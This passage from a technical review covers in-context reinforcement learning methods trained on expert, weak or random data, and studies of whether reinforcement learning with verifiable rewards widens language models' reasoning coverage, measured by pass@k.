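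In the middle room, a single episode is too short to search the whole room, so the agent has to remember where it has already searched. But AD and DPT could take in only the last two episodes. The training goals are also much sparser in the larger rooms, which makes interpolation harder. Schmied and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately, so the failure could come from limited memory, sparse training goals or both.

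The paper's own method, RA-DT, fits the memory explanation. It stores all the agent's experience in the new task and retrieves the parts that resemble the current situation, favoring those from high-scoring episodes. RA-DT was near-optimal in the small room. It was also the best method in the larger rooms, though well short of optimal. In mazes of 15 × 15 cells, it was the only method that improved over 30 episodes, with a reward of about 0.65 in the mazes it had trained on and 0.4 in new ones.

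In Schmied and colleagues' experiments beyond grid worlds, no method improved over successive episodes on held-out tasks. They pretrained on 45 robot-arm tasks and tested on 5 others. For simulated bodies, they pretrained on 11 tasks and tested on 5, and for video games, they pretrained on 12 and tested on 4. RA-DT had higher average scores on the held-out tasks, but it had them from the start.

They suggest that a few dozen training tasks are too few, so every new task is far from all of them. They also point out that a model that only predicts the next action cannot learn whether an action was good, so it may repeat its own mistakes. Later results are better on variations of a single task. On a sparse-reward pick-and-place task with hidden targets, S-ICQL scored 425 and DPT scored 235. Generalizing to variations of one task is still a much smaller step than generalizing to a different kind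 of task.

### Pretraining on weak data

DPT's labels come from an expert, and AD needs complete learning records. A model that imitates data containing only mediocre behaviour will be mediocre too. When Liu and colleagues ran Dark Room tests with data that mixed optimal and random actions, DPT scored 22, AD 43 and S-ICQL 66. Their DPT appears to have copied the recorded actions, which would explain why it did so much worse than the original DPT.

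In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) train a policy, DIT, to copy recorded actions, giving better actions more weight. A pair of transformers estimates each action's advantage from the history before it, and the weights are computed from these estimates much as in IQL. They pretrained DIT on Dark Room data with less than 30 per cent of the optimal reward. On the 20 held-out goals, it started below DPT and AD but soon overtook both. Copying the same data without the weights did poorly, which they attribute to weak exploration.

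The data were weak but not purely random, because at each step the recorded agent took the best action with some fixed probability. Dong and colleagues think it "highly unlikely" that a model could infer near-optimal actions from random trajectories alone.

*From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that goes against this. Its method, QTPT, trains the transformer on Q-learning targets, so the model predicts the value of each action given the history instead of copying the recorded action. The table gives QTPT's Dark Room reward for two kinds of pretraining data.

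| Version | Random data | Expert data |
|---|---|---|
| QTPT | 14.46 | 18.29 |
| Recorded returns in place of Q-learning targets | 9.33 | 13.77 |
| No history as input | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Without the history, the model has no information about where the goal is and scores almost nothing, so the other scores come from adaptation. Lin and colleagues report that random data can outperform expert data in another Dark Room comparison, because random steps cover more of the room. The intervals around 14.46 and 18.29 overlap, so the two findings may not conflict.

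The disagreement with Dong and colleagues probably comes from the learning rule. DIT estimates how much better an action was than what the recorded behaviour usually achieved, and when that behaviour is random, this gives only one round of improvement. Q-learning is not limited to one round, because it can stitch pieces of random behaviour into a direct route.

However, Lin and colleagues' guarantee requires data that cover the best policy, and its bound grows with the square root of a coverage number L, the inverse of the probability of the rarest recorded combination of history and action. For 100 random steps with five possible actions, L is about 10⁷⁰. The guarantee also requires a finite ratio between test and pretraining tasks, as DPT's does.

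### When no record shows any exploring

Laskin and colleagues tested what happens when the training data don't show an agent learning. They trained a comparison model, Expert Distillation, with the same architecture and method as AD but only on expert trajectories. It did poorly on the slot machines, both in the familiar setting and after the odd and even machines swapped roles. An expert's tenth episode looks like its first, so the data contain no examples of an agent using a failure to choose its next attempt.

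DPT explores even though its labels contain no exploration either. The difference is in the histories. A random walker's path reveals nothing about the goal except through the rewards it meets. Lee and colleagues prove that data-collection policies lead to the same pretrained model if they act only on what they have observed and cover the same histories. An expert breaks the first condition because it already knows the goal, and its path reveals that goal.

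Suppose half the corridors again have the reward of 10 at the right end and half don't, but an expert who knows which is which produces every history. The expert walks left only when the right end is empty, so a model pretrained on these histories learns that a leftward history means left is best. In a new corridor, the model goes left or right with equal probability in its first episode. If it goes left, its history looks like an expert's, so it keeps going left, even though that first walk revealed nothing about the right end. Half of such agents would keep earning 0.90 in a corridor where they could earn 6.30.

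Dai and colleagues correct a related bias, in which a model trained on recorded actions favours whatever the recording policy preferred. They weight each action by its probability under random behaviour divided by its probability under the recording policy. If 1 per cent of the recorded steps go right and the rest go left, each step right gets a weight of 50 and each step left about 0.5. They also label every episode by whether it beat all earlier ones, and at test time they prompt the model to produce an episode that does. Their model learned new grid tasks in tens of episodes, while AD needs hundreds.

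Neither correction helps if no recorded agent in any training corridor ever stepped right, because the data then contains no rightward step to weight by 50 and no episode above 0.90 to label.

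## Does the same limit appear when language models are tuned by reinforcement learning?

Language models are trained in two stages, much like agents in offline-to-online reinforcement learning. A model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The text serves as the offline data, its writers are the behaviour policy, and next-token prediction is behaviour cloning. The model then writes several answers to a question, a program checks each one, and training makes the correct answers more likely. Researchers call this second stage reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and use it mainly for mathematics and code. Ni and colleagues class it as a form of online fine-tuning.

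The comparison with language models is loose. The corridor data held one action per cell, while pretraining text contains many ways of solving nearly every kind of problem. The prompt also states the task, so the model is given its goal, although reaching it may take thousands of tokens.

A language model normally gives some probability to every token, and therefore to every finite answer (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025, *The Invisible Leash?*). An answer that the training text does not support is like the corridor's right end for an agent that makes a few random moves. The model could produce it, but perhaps not in any realistic number of attempts.

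### The arithmetic of discovery

If a correct answer has probability p per attempt, k independent attempts find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance per attempt | 8 attempts | 256 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8% | 92% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 23% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0008% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 10% |

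Training usually gives each question only 8 or 16 attempts at a time, so a question with p = 0.001 will nearly always produce nothing but failures. In a common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), such a question teaches the model nothing. GRPO scores each answer against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of eight answers is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call such a set of answers a zero-advantage group and note that these groups arise on exactly the questions where the model most needs to learn something new.

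Some algorithms learn from a group of failed answers by making each one less likely, but this doesn't indicate which answer is right.

### Does training go beyond the base model?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR by sampling many answers to each question. It measured pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k answers is correct. The mathematics models were Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and LLaMA-3.1 with 8 billion, tested on six benchmarks ranging from school arithmetic to competition problems. The paper also covered code generation and questions about images.

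The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

In a separate run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition questions and tested it on 821 others. The table gives the percentage solved.

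| Training steps | Training questions, 1 attempt | Training questions, 256 attempts | Test questions, 1 attempt | Test questions, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

By the end of training, the model answered nearly three times as many new questions correctly on the first attempt as before, but it solved about 43 fewer of the 821 questions when given 256 attempts.

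On the 30 questions of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the base model solved 23, including all 19 that the trained model solved. Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest arithmetic questions and found that the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25.

These results concern answer coverage, meaning which questions a model can get right within a fixed number of attempts. Yue and colleagues also conclude that RLVR adds no fundamentally new reasoning abilities, but they have less evidence for this. Their most direct test measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's answers, and it used two questions.

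They suggest that pretraining both helps and limits the model. It makes sensible answers likely enough to earn some reward, but answers that depart from familiar patterns are usually nonsense and earn none. Distillation, which in effect adds offline data by training the model on a stronger model's written solutions, did raise the whole pass@k curve.

### Gains that losses hide

Pass@256 can fall even when a model learns to solve new questions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked, through training, the questions that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, mostly early on, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others.

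Their explanation is that most training goes to questions the model can already solve. If one attempt in eight succeeds, 256 attempts will almost certainly include a success, so more training can't improve pass@256 for that question. The training still narrows the model's range of answers, much as fine-tuning narrows a control agent's range of actions. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training questions, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

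Updating the model only on questions with no success in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model on both benchmarks. A refined version, which weights questions by how much they can still add to coverage, also gained on the 2025 AIME, from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent, or three more questions out of 30. On the other three benchmarks it gained at most 0.4 points, so the method mostly prevents losses rather than producing gains.

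### Training for longer

*ProRL* (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and argued that this let it solve problems that the base model could not. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that training first narrows the range of problems a model can solve and later widens it.

Wu and colleagues compared ProRL with its base model question by question, allowing up to 16,384 attempts per question on some tasks. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never did, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the base model could solve. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL answered 96 per cent correctly at the first attempt, against 12 per cent for the base model, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL scored 28 per cent and the base model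 4 per cent with one attempt, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30 per cent and the base model 40 per cent.

The order of events also did not fit the two-stage proposal. On two benchmarks, the model's coverage rose partway through training but ended below its starting level. In Chen and colleagues' runs, the newly solved questions also appeared early in training.

In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, training for four times as many steps did raise pass@64 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 74.6 to 76.2 per cent. That experiment drew its questions without repeats from a pool of 17,000, whereas Chen and colleagues went through about 7,500 questions twenty times, so new questions may matter more than the number of steps.

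### Building long answers from short ones

The counterargument most relevant to new abilities is that a model doesn't need to stumble on a complete answer to a hard question if it can assemble one from steps it learned on easier questions. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an answer that requires five independent steps. If each step succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the whole answer succeeds with probability 0.3⁵ = 0.0024. Raising each step to 70 per cent gives 0.7⁵ = 0.168, about 70 times as high.

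Models trained on single operations in four invented algebras, one based on the moves of a Rubik's cube, were tested on chains of two to five operations. They learned to solve 22.6 per cent of the chains they had failed in all 128 attempts before training, and their average success rate on these newly solved chains was about 60 per cent. Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had already mastered.

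A model that succeeds at a rate of 0.0024 will still fail 128 times in a row 73 per cent of the time, so some of these seemingly impossible chains were probably just rare. Whether the result counts as a new ability depends on whether "ability" means succeeding reliably or having any chance of success.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, designed a test that is less open to this objection. They pretrained a small model on strings of letters and rules for rewriting them, such as replacing "dff" with "b". The model then had to reduce a string to a single letter within 256 tokens, and it earned a reward only if the final letter was right. The harder strings were too long to reduce one rule at a time within that limit.

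At the two hardest levels, the pretrained model failed all 1,024 attempts on each of 32 strings. After reinforcement learning on easier strings, the model solved strings at these levels within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one step, such as replacing "bae" directly with "a", although pretraining contained only single-rule steps. The token limit made these strings unsolvable for the pretrained model, which might have solved them with more tokens. But the combined step is new, and the researchers could check every step against the known rules.

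The model later learned to combine rules that shorten a string when those rules often followed one another in the pretraining data. It hardly learned to do so when the data had about the same share of shortening steps but fewer of them in a row. The coverage coefficient would not capture this difference, because it ignores the order of steps.

A repeat of the experiment used Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits. The model first learned single simplifications from examples. After tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four difficulty levels within 16 attempts, while the version before GRPO rarely solved any within 1,024. On 7 of 9 circuits, the tuned model also correctly applied a combined simplification that its training had never required.

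Larger models show the same tendency. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on pairs of problems in which solving the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 78 per cent, compared with 58 per cent after ordinary training.

This kind of transfer has limits. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models handled more numbers than they had trained on, but stayed weak on some arrangements of the same number of steps. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested a model that navigates mazes from pictures. Training extended its reach from about two steps to six, but it still failed at about eight or more. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69 per cent on separate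 mathematical skills after training, but gained nothing on problems that combined greatest common divisors with polynomial roots. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

### Paying for unusual answers

*Count Counts* (2025) explains that exploration bonuses are harder to use on text than in a maze, because answers vary in length and the number of possible next tokens is huge. A bonus can also reward novelty that has nothing to do with the question. *CDE* (2025) gives the model a bonus for answers it considered unlikely, but caps the bonus at a fraction of the reward for a correct answer.

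*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* gives a novelty bonus only for correct answers, because its models otherwise got the bonus by writing unfamiliar nonsense. Still, adding the bonus to ordinary training lowered mathematics scores slightly and scores on tests of general knowledge, logic and instruction-following to below the base model's. The reward depends only on mathematics, so training does not correct declines in other skills.

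With separate explorers, the student model first learns from at most 500 of their correct answers per round, using the shortest for each question, and then trains on correctness alone. The results are for Qwen3-1.7B, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | 1 attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 43.4 | 73.8 |
| Ordinary RLVR | 45.6 | 74.6 |
| Ordinary RLVR with novelty bonus | 45.1 | 74.4 |
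| Ordinary RLVR, four times as long | 47.3 | 76.2 |
| Separate explorers, several rounds | 51.8 | 83.0 |

The nine-point gain at 64 attempts is in coverage. The student's answers also used more varied methods, but the explorers had to reach a correct answer before there was anything to pass on to the student.

Cai and colleagues sample a model 256 times per question to find the limit of what it can solve. Before each of three rounds of reinforcement learning, they train it on a stronger model's solutions to 20 questions near that limit. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. A few well-chosen demonstrations can apparently help where many failed attempts do not, as in the grid worlds where two trajectories were enough.

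### What about current models?

All the models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and several date from 2024. The strongest models of late 2026 have proved theorems that were unproved when their training text was written, so training text does not set a fixed limit on the answers a model can produce.

Those proofs don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed. The systems behind them differ from Yue and colleagues' models in pretraining and scale, and they can work through a problem over many steps, which Yue and colleagues had named as a possible way past the limit. They can also make far more attempts. If a program rejects every faulty proof, a model with a one-in-a-million chance of a correct proof per try will almost certainly find one in ten million tries, even if training has added nothing to its coverage. To separate the effect of training from that of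 extra attempts, someone would have to sample a frontier model's base version as often as the trained model on the same problems.
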